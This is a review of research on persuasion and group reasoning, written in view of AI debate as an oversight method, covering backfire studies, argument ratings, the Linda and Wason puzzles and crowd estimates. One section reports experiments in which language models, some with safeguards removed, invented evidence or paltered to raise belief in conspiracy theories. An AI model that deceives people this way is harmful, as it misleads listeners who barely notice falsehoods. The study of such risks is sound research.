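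Backfire, where a case against someone's view strengthens that view, does not seem to be common. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They tested corrections on 52 politically divisive topics, chosen because they had most reason to expect backfire there, and none of the corrections produced it. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) looked for the same effect on policy opinions in three survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They assigned information at random, so they could compare people who received an unwelcome argument with similar people who had not. Lord and colleagues couldn't make that comparison, because all of their students had read both studies. Guess and Coppock found no evidence of backlash, even under conditions that should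 have favoured it.

These experiments measure the average change in a group, so they can't rule out that a few people in each group became more convinced of their view while the rest moved toward the correction. But they make it unlikely that a sound correction generally drives the people who most need it further from the truth.

### Opposite sides that move together

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book about randomised experiments on political persuasion, Coppock found that nearly everyone moved a little in the direction of the information they received, and that people on opposite political sides moved by similar amounts. Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage rate the policy at 80 out of 100 and opponents rate it at 30. If both groups read an argument against it and drop by five points, to 75 and 25, both have been persuaded a little but they are still 50 points apart.

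If the groups then read an equally good argument in favour, they may return to 80 and 30. A debate could therefore persuade its whole audience twice and leave both figures unchanged. Outside the laboratory, a supporter may hear ten arguments for the policy and one against it in a month, while an opponent hears the reverse. The groups can then stay apart or drift further apart, even though each argument moves both groups equally.

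The effects also wear off. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan observed that false beliefs typically survive in public opinion for years after being debunked. He attributed this partly to politicians and media repeating the claims and to people tying them to a group identity. He thought better corrections would help, but that disrupting the flow of false claims from politicians and media would help more.

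A widening gap does not prove bias either. In the example of the company accounts, the judges who began at 50% and 1% gave the evidence the same weight and both moved up, to 94% and 14%, but the gap between them grew from 49 to 80 percentage points. When background beliefs are more complicated, two people can even move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence without either reasoning badly. An experimenter therefore needs more than a judge's continued disagreement to show that the judge is biased.

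### How good an argument seems

People may move towards an argument's conclusion and still think the argument is bad. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) asked people how strongly they believed eight political claims, then showed them arguments of the kind that appear on social media and asked how good each one was. Participants' ratings depended more on whether they already believed the claim than on whether the argument gave evidence that strongly supported its conclusion.

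In a later experiment, which FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* lists as a successful replication, people again preferred arguments that matched their beliefs, but they also rated good arguments above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones above appeals to authority. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference among 840 British adults who read identical arguments about immigration. Whether they were favourable to immigrants or opposed, people thought the arguments for their own side were stronger.

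It is less clear whether strong beliefs make people worse at telling good arguments from bad. A person can be generous to every argument on one side and still notice which is best. In an earlier analysis reported in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) reduced each rating to "strong" or "weak" and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. Their other analysis of the same ratings showed no such pattern, and they suspected the difference came from the assumptions behind the two statistical methods.

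It can be reasonable to judge an argument by what one already believes. A physicist is right to distrust a perpetual motion machine before she has found its flaw. But the same habit misleads her if she is wrong about the subject, and debate is meant to help when the judge may be wrong.

Ratings of arguments and changes of belief measure different things. A judge asked which debater argued better is rating arguments, and her prior beliefs strongly influence that rating. If she gives the probability of each answer before and after the debate, the experimenter can see whether she moved towards the truth even while preferring the other side's case. A training procedure that rewards only the winner would discard that information.

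### What a reply repairs

In most of this research, people get an argument or a correction on its own. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, 2019) tests something closer to a debate, in which an advocate for science answers a denier in front of an audience. It compares two kinds of reply. The advocate can correct the facts, for example by describing a vaccine's safety record when the denier says it isn't safe enough, or expose the denier's technique, by pointing out that he is asking for perfect safety, which no medical treatment can offer.

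Across six experiments, audiences were least favourable towards vaccination and similar behaviour when nobody answered the denier. Either kind of reply reduced the damage. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that combining the two worked better than using one, or that replying backfired, even among the groups they considered most vulnerable. Exposing a technique is useful to a debater with little time, because deniers use the same few techniques on many subjects and she can prepare in advance.

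These results suggest that the audience is worse off when an advocate stays away than when the advocate turns up and replies. They don't show that holding the discussion was a good idea, because an audience that never heard the denier would not have been influenced. Schmid and Betsch measured attitudes and intentions, not the accuracy of people's verdicts. In a real debate, the denier could also answer the reply.

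### AI systems that argue against a false belief

Language models let researchers test tailored arguments on thousands of people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and give the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

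The three researchers give an example in a popular article on the work, which appeared in Slovenian as *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*. People who think the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 often point out that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. The chatbot agrees, but cites the American Institute of Steel Construction to show that the fuel burns hot enough to more than halve the steel's strength, which is enough to bring down such a tower. A relative at a family lunch is unlikely to know this, and a general leaflet might address a different point.

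The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% of its starting level, and around a quarter of the participants no longer believed it. When Costello and colleagues asked again two months later, the drop was just as large. The arguments also seem to have been honest. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

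Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published by the journal *Science*, later reported that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code had added rows to their public dataset. Their corrected data, released in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, contain complete answers from 2,044 believers and still show belief falling by about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two separate experiments.

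Other experiments have tested what causes the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference. They attribute the effect mainly to the evidence that the model supplies. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a human. The effect is encouraging for debate because it suggests that people with firm beliefs will listen to evidence if it answers their actual reasons. But in all of these experiments the AI system was arguing for the truth.

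### When the AI system argues for the falsehood

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Only people who began between 25 and 75 took part, which avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

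Three of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, first with its safeguards removed, then in its standard form, and then with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models. The researchers told the models they could invent evidence in every experiment except the one with the truthfulness instruction.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
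|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When allowed to lie, the models raised belief in the theories about as well as they lowered it. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and ended 99% confident after a conversation in which GPT-4o made up evidence for the theory. In the first experiment, participants also thought the model arguing for the conspiracy made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the model arguing against it.

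The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which the table leaves out because it mostly refused its instructions. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and usually argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince. This protection came from the model's behaviour rather than from people detecting a lie, so a developer who wanted to mislead people could remove it by choosing or training a different model.

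The instruction to be truthful worked partly in the same way. GPT-4o failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations, and in those cases belief fell. But when it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as without the instruction. Belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call *paltering*. Kovařík and Carey's debaters did the same in theory. A rule against false statements therefore helps, but somebody still has to supply the missing facts.

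### Volume and accuracy

A model may also become less accurate as it becomes more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people, across 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The instruction that worked best was to supply plenty of information. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged a risk of this kind.

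*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled people. A human or an AI system argued by text message for one of ten positions on British policy, and the listener rated their agreement with the position before and after. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

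The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The listeners showed little sign of backfire. Among those who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

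The AI systems wrote 294 words in a typical message and answered in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI system and seeing what it would have said in their place. After this coaching, those debaters still lost by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI system to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

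The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their views, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. These correlations between group averages can't establish that extra claims caused the extra persuasion, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. A longer message may also happen to contain a better argument, or may make the writer seem to have a strong case.

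The listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners were as likely to feel they had learnt a lot when the claims were inaccurate as when they were accurate. Still, a persuader can be both more accurate and highly persuasive. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

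Most of the effect didn't last. When the researchers contacted the listeners again after five to ten months, the shift produced by AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Costello and colleagues' participants had kept their doubts for two months, but they had discussed a factual belief and the evidence for it, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues asked about policies and waited several times longer. The two results therefore don't show whether one kind of change is more durable.

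### Whether truth has an advantage without a reply

When the speaker is free to lie, the true side has little or no advantage in changing average belief. Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments do show signs of an advantage in producing large changes. In the first experiment, the model could make a false conspiracy theory seem more plausible to many people, but only 7% of those who heard the case for a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 16% of those who heard the case against one.

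The advantage was larger for what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. The case in favour increased the sharing of supportive posts by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more careful with a claim when their reputation is at stake. However, nobody published their post, so the experiment measured only what people said they would share, which is an imperfect guide to what they do.

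The corrections at the end of the experiments are the closest thing to a reply. After people who had heard the false case rated their belief again, the researchers told them that the AI system might have deceived them. A second AI system then read the whole conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, so participants finished about 6 points below where they had begun. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against the conspiracy theory also received a correction, but the effect of that case remained intact.

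That supports Irving and colleagues' claim about lies and refutations, with large reservations. A debater could not open with an official announcement that the opponent had probably lied. The correcting system also had the original instructions, including which side was allowed to invent evidence. The first system could not reply, whereas a liar in a debate would have defended the invented facts or accused the corrector of inventing its own.

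### What a missing opponent changes

Adding up two one-sided effects is a poor way to predict the result of a debate, because debaters can also attack each other's evidence. An AI system with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points in one group and lowered it by 12.1 in another, so the sum would predict little change in belief after a debate between two such systems. But if one debater shows that an important document is a forgery, the listener may stop trusting the rest of the other side's evidence. A listener impressed mainly by the number of claims may be unmoved by that refutation when 36 other claims remain.

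The rules of a debate also affect how much speed helps. A lone persuader can use as many words as the listener will tolerate, whereas debaters usually have equal limits. Under equal limits, neither of two AI systems can gain an advantage by writing faster, though one may still fit more claims into its turn. But equal limits favour the side whose claims take longer to answer than to make, as in the example of the medicine. The experiments with a single speaker did not measure how long the claims took to answer, because nobody had to answer them.

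These experiments also can't show whether a listener has become more accurate or only more sceptical. Since 91% of the theories in the 2026 experiments were false, a model that made people doubt whatever they discussed would have brought most of them closer to the truth. On questions such as the right policy for Britain, researchers can measure persuasion but have no agreed answer to score it against. Consultancy with assigned answers avoids both problems, because the adviser's answer is right half the time and the experimenters know when.

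## Group experiments on problems with a provable answer

Nobody argued against the speakers in those experiments. In a small group that has to agree on the answer to a puzzle, anyone who doubts an argument can reply to it. If the puzzle has a provable answer, researchers can also check whether the group got it right.

### The Wason selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known of these puzzles in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Someone claims that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the claim is true?

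Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 can break it, because the rule allows even numbers with any letter. Few people find this answer, but most can follow it once somebody explains it.

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to people working alone and to small groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports that about 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 70% of the groups that discussed it from the start. Later experiments found smaller differences, of 9% for individuals against 50% for groups, and 20% against 63%.

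A group can beat its average member just because one person in it knows the answer. If 9% of people can solve the task, a random group of five has a 38% chance of including at least one person who can. Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than that, so some of them probably worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. Moshman and Geil concluded that the members had reasoned together, not just imitated each other or given in to pressure. If 20% of people can solve the task, the chance that a group of five includes one of them rises to 67%, which is enough to explain a success rate of 63%.

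### When the truth wins

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied how groups turn their members' initial answers into a decision. On some problems, a group adopts the right answer if even one member proposes it, a pattern he called *truth wins*. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, give algebra problems as an example. On vocabulary, analogies and general knowledge, the right answer usually needs two supporters to be adopted, which Laughlin called *truth-supported wins*. On matters of judgement, such as a mock jury's verdict, the larger faction tends to win whether or not it is right.

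Laughlin and Ellis explained the difference by how *demonstrable* the answer is, meaning whether someone who has found it can show the others that it is right. They gave four conditions:

1. The members agree on a system, such as arithmetic or logic, for working out the answer.
2. They have enough information to work it out.
3. At least one member knows the answer and has the ability and motivation to demonstrate it.
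4. The others can recognise a correct answer when they see one.

The Wason task meets these conditions for most adults, who share the necessary logic and can see all the information they need. Levine and Smith stress that relatively few group tasks meet all four conditions, and that whether a task meets them depends partly on who is in the group. For example, an algebra problem has no demonstrable answer among people who never learnt algebra.

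A task can also be demonstrable in one part and not in another. In one of Laughlin's experiments, groups had to discover a secret rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds". They chose a card, and the experimenter told them whether it fitted the rule. Anyone could show that a proposed rule conflicted with the cards already played. But when several rules still fitted, the groups often tested whichever had the most supporters. The groups usually settled on the correct rule in the end, because further cards could eliminate only incorrect rules.

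### Arguments or confidence

A correct member may persuade the group because her argument is better or because she sounds surer. People who are right tend to be more confident, so "truth wins" fits both explanations. In an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and 7 of 12 did so when it was wrong.

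Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence. They suspected that some cases where confidence appeared to decide the outcome involved people who had guessed the right option on a multiple-choice test. A lucky guesser is likely to be unsure and has no argument to offer. They therefore used problems that people could hardly solve by luck, or counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it.

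Trouche and colleagues first tested arguments without a speaker. Forty-two students in Paris worked on three short problems, including one about a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant. One argument for the right answer was that a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 add up to $1.10. The researchers chose arguments of similar length for the right and wrong answers, with no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess".

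A larger online test used a problem in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

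| Test | Wrong at first, then read the right argument | Right at first, then read the wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Three short problems | 18 of 40 switched | 0 of 35 switched |
| Linda problem | 65 of 166 switched | 0 of 19 switched |
| Linda problem, both arguments shown | 21 of 50 switched | 0 of 5 switched |
| Linda problem, arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 switched | 0 of 20 switched |

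The first row counts answers, since each student solved three problems, and the others count people. Overall, about 43% of the wrong answers changed and none of the right ones did. At those rates, an exchange raises accuracy no matter how many people start out right, unlike the imaginary debate in which 20% of the correct judges changed their minds. The result for people who saw both arguments is the most relevant to debate. But only five of them began with the right answer, which is far too few to show that a wrong argument never works.

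Trouche and colleagues also checked that people were responding to the logic and not the wording. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. The information given doesn't settle that question, and the argument that worked before is invalid. Only one of the 26 people who began with the right answer abandoned it after reading both arguments.

Listeners who were confident in a wrong answer were no less likely to be persuaded by a good argument. Among people who got the original Linda problem wrong, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance. Their most common confidence rating was the highest on the scale. Still, more than half of the people who read a short, valid proof kept the wrong answer. The proof was printed, so no one could rephrase it for readers who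 missed the point.

### When the correct member was less sure

Trouche and colleagues next had students in Switzerland solve the Linda problem alone and then in groups of three to five. In the 22 groups they analysed, 22% of the students were right before the discussion and 63% afterwards. Eleven groups began with at least one correct member, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them, one member convinced the others, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three other groups found the right answer although every member had started with the wrong one.

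In four of the 11 groups, the most confident member had been wrong. The right answer won in all four, as it did in the two groups whose correct members were, on average, no more confident than the rest. These numbers are small, and the correct students were fairly sure of their answers, rating their confidence at 74% on average. Aramovich and Larson (2013) had found that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes failed to mention it when they lacked confidence.

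Trouche and colleagues also left out a group that had a correct member but didn't adopt her answer. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, since a widower or someone in a civil union may not clearly be either. They understood the logic, and their objection was reasonable, but it shows that Laughlin and Ellis's first condition can easily fail, even on a three-sentence puzzle.

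Students who had merely deferred to the correct member of their group should have struggled with a new problem, so each student worked on two more puzzles alone. One had the same logic as the Linda problem. The other looked similar, but its answer was "cannot be determined", so repeating "yes" would not work. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both. The other 24 may have accepted the answer without fully understanding it.

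The last experiment gave 151 French children aged about ten arithmetic problems to solve. On two of the problems, the results were similar to those for adults. In 12 discussions, no child with the right answer was the single most confident member, but 11 of those groups adopted the right answer. Children who had come across the right answer in discussion later did about as well on new problems as children who had heard the experimenter explain it.

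In the third problem, the children had to work out how much a collector gains if he buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €10 on each sale, or €20 in total, but many people say €10, because he seems to lose €10 when he buys the stamp back for more than he sold it for. Only 8 of the 13 groups that began with a correct member adopted the right answer. When a correct child was not the single most confident member, four groups out of seven were right.

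The children who were right could add up the payments, but Trouche and colleagues suspect they couldn't explain why it was wrong to subtract the supposed loss. Johnson and Torcivia saw the same difficulty in pairs of adults in 1967. In another experiment, the share of students who gave the tempting answer fell from 46% to 12% when the collector traded two different objects. A sound proof may therefore not be enough when the judge also has an appealing argument for the wrong answer, unless somebody shows why that argument fails.

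### The argumentative theory of reasoning

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that people reason badly alone and much better together because the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with other people. Their *argumentative theory* differs from the usual view that reasoning exists to help individuals correct their intuitions. When a listener doesn't fully trust a speaker, he can still convince her by giving reasons, and she can still accept useful information from him by assessing them.

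Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), makes different predictions for speakers and listeners. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for arguments against his own position, so he should show *myside bias*, the tendency to produce and favour arguments for what one already believes. *Natural born arguers* distinguishes this from a general wish to confirm things, because people also look for reasons *against* claims they reject.

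We should also expect speakers to be lazy. Suppose Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter, and Sarah replies that hers would be longer. Martin can then point out that she goes to work only twice a week. He could have prepared for that objection, but she might have raised any of a dozen others, so waiting took less effort. When he reasons alone, nobody objects, so he keeps his first argument. People get the bat and ball problem wrong in the same way. They notice that $1 and 10 cents make $1.10, which supports their intuition that the ball costs 10 cents, and don't check that the bat would then cost only 90 cents more than the ball.

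Listeners, by contrast, should be demanding, because a poor argument could mislead them, but willing to accept a strong one that contradicts their beliefs. Reasoning should therefore work best when people disagree and can answer each other. If they all agree from the start, Mercier expects them to pile up supporting arguments that nobody examines, and perhaps to become more extreme.

The theory offers some support for debate, because debaters can be as one-sided as they like if their opponents supply the criticism. It also suggests that arranging for opponents to criticize each other is easier than training people to be impartial. *Natural born arguers* cites evidence that intelligent, educated and open-minded people also show myside bias, and that paying them for correct answers doesn't change this.

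### Objections to the theory

Experiments in which people hear a case against their view seem to contradict the claim that listeners are objective. Edwards and Smith found that people judged unwelcome arguments weaker, and Yousefi and colleagues found that people on both sides of the immigration debate preferred arguments for their own position. Mercier replies that a listener can recognise a good point and still reject the conclusion, because one point may not outweigh everything else she believes. She may then produce counterarguments, which are prone to myside bias. Most experiments don't let the speaker answer them, as he could in a conversation.

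This reply explains why people don't change their minds, but is less convincing about how they rate an argument's quality. Someone who accepts a point without accepting its conclusion should still be able to rate it fairly. Trouche and colleagues offer a narrower explanation for their own results. The Linda argument is so simple that some people may have seen its force at once, before they began looking for objections. Few arguments about policy are convincing that quickly. Trouche and colleagues said that researchers would need to test their explanation with other arguments and beliefs.

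"Truth wins" also risks becoming true by definition. If an answer is demonstrable partly because other people can recognise that it is correct, then whenever a correct member fails to persuade the group, one can say the answer was not demonstrable. Levin and Druyan (1993) found that groups of schoolchildren did worse after discussing a physics problem. Trouche and colleagues reply that the problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which 13-year-olds had presumably never learnt. The children with the wrong answer may even have had the better arguments. That is plausible, but "truth wins" would be a more useful prediction if researchers could tell beforehand whether the conditions for demonstrability hold.

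Nate Meikle and colleagues have tried to measure the conditions for task demonstrability. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, reports that they wrote 42 statements, such as "My group had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do." About 200 people judged how well each statement matched the conditions, and the researchers kept 12. About 200 other people then used those 12 to rate a team they had worked in. These ratings record how members think their team worked, so they cannot by themselves show that teams with high scores reached better answers.

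Massolo and colleagues present a harder case, because their problems had provable answers that required no special concepts. They asked Argentine students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. One argument had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses. Its conclusion, that some writers are not famous women, is believable but doesn't follow, because the premises allow every writer to be a famous woman.

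Groups of three to five judged 81% of the valid arguments correctly, compared with 68% for individuals. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups were right only 50% of the time, compared with 61% for individuals. This drop is less certain than it looks, because the analysis counted each of the 120 group members separately although each group gave a single answer. In a second experiment, students worked alone and then in groups, and again improved only on valid arguments.

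Mercier's account may explain part of this. If everyone in a group finds a conclusion believable, nobody has a reason to attack it. To show that an argument is invalid, someone has to think of a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and people rarely look for one when they like the conclusion. Moshman later acknowledged that groups can be less rational than their members, depending on their size and circumstances.

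None of these experiments can show what reasoning evolved to do. People might reason better together because reasoning evolved for persuasion, or because it evolved for finding the truth and works best when several people share the task. The case for exchanging arguments doesn't depend on which explanation is correct.

### What AI debate would share with these tasks

Many people who couldn't solve the Wason and Linda problems could recognise the answer when they read an argument for it, even though it came from a stranger with no authority. Debate needs answers that can be recognised in this way. The judge in an AI debate is in a similar position if the honest debater can reduce the dispute to something equally easy to check. An assigned opponent could also attack a believable falsehood that a friendly group would let pass.

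The people in these experiments could see the whole problem. In debate tests with information asymmetry, the judge can't see all of it, so Laughlin and Ellis's second condition, that the group has enough information to solve the problem, may fail. The fourth condition is that someone with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. The proof in the Linda problem takes one sentence, but this condition may fail on expert questions, and in an obfuscated argument even the honest debater can't find the error.

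The students who argued for wrong answers also believed them, and had no training in making falsehoods persuasive. This is why Irving and Askell asked for tests of debate to include skilled liars. The printed arguments were about equally long, so nobody could win by making more claims, which may be how the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments won.

People with opposed interests can still learn the right answer. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions in which the participants' interests could conflict. People learnt as much as in ordinary groups and could apply what they learnt to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attributed this to the pooling of information and to feedback from the payoffs. An experimenter who knows the solution can pay people for being right, but in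 an AI debate about a question whose answer nobody knows, the debaters' reward depends only on the judge.

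## Group experiments where nobody can prove the answer

Five people guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower may each have reasons, but none can prove a figure to the others the way someone who has solved the Linda problem can prove the answer. A committee choosing between job candidates has the same difficulty. Researchers can still measure how accurate such groups are by looking up the height beforehand or writing the candidates' files themselves.

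### Discussion followed by averaging

When many people guess a number independently, the average is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, because high and low guesses partly cancel out. Researchers call this the *wisdom of crowds*. Like a majority vote, averaging can't remove an error that most people share.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested whether a short discussion improves people's answers in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterward, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

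The main analysis covered the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of three group answers was more accurate than the average of 15 first guesses. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. But a single group did no better than five people who had not talked.

A made-up example shows how the average of four groups' answers can be more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual guesses. Suppose individuals guess 60 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 180 metres. The average of 1,400 guesses will be off by about 60 metres, because averaging removes nearly all the scatter but none of the shared error. Now suppose groups of five, after talking, are only 20 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres. One group's answer will typically be off by 102 metres, about as much as the average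 of five separate guesses. Averaging four groups' answers halves the scatter and reduces the typical error to 54 metres, which is lower than averaging any number of individual guesses could achieve.

The measurements fit this explanation. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their own members' first guesses, although the evidence for this difference was modest. Discussion also brought guesses closer together within each group while pushing the groups further apart. As a result, when Navajas and colleagues averaged revised guesses from people in different groups, the error was 26% smaller than when they averaged the same number of guesses from people in the same group.

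A second chance to think explains very little of the gain. On the four questions that the groups didn't discuss, error was less than 3% lower for averages of the second guesses than for averages of the first. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven simple rules that groups might have followed, such as taking the median or adopting the most confident member's guess. All seven were less accurate than the real groups.

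The researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students, who rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" at 7.7 out of 10 as a description of how they had decided. They rated "We averaged our estimates" between 3.5 and 5.0, depending on the question. But they also gave at least 6.0 to following whoever sounded most confident. People may also prefer to remember a minute of guessing as reasoning.

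### Numbers without reasons

An earlier experiment had given researchers a reason to keep people apart. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006, and paid them for good answers. The students took part in sessions of 12, sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. They gave five estimates in a row for each question, and between rounds they saw the group's average estimate, all 12 estimates, or nothing.

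Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group as a whole became hardly more accurate. A piece of algebra shows how this is possible. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people start at 70, 90, 110 and 170, then move towards their average:

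| Stage | Estimates | Average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70, 90, 110, 170 | 110 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 |
| Halfway to the average | 90, 100, 110, 140 | 110 | 450 | 350 | 100 |
| Nine-tenths of the way | 106, 108, 110, 116 | 110 | 114 | 14 | 100 |

The members become far more accurate, but the average doesn't move, and their agreement can now mislead an outsider. Their first estimates ranged from 70 to 170, so an outsider could see that the answer might lie anywhere in that range. Their final estimates range from 106 to 116, and all four are too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore showed that social influence can make the spread of a crowd's answers a worse guide to its uncertainty. They did not show that it makes the average worse, and in their data the average improved slightly.

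The kind of average matters too. The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary mean of the students' first estimates was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less influence, was 174. Navajas and colleagues dealt with this problem by discarding the most extreme answers.

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) suspected that people needed reasons as well as numbers to improve their estimates. They had groups of eight to ten students discuss 16 questions in an online chat, with 90 seconds for each question and everyone's first estimates on the screen. After the discussion, the students' individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or for the group's. Students who answered twice without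 talking did not improve on any question.

That comparison contradicts Lorenz and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because it scores individuals, and as the table shows, individuals can improve a great deal just by moving towards the middle. Gürçay and colleagues' model also leaves out arguments. It predicts a person's second estimate from the first one, the group's median and the person's confidence. In this model, someone who thinks she will do better than four people in a group of ten gives her own estimate a weight of 40% and the median 60%. Navajas and colleagues offer better evidence for discussion because they compared averages with averages.

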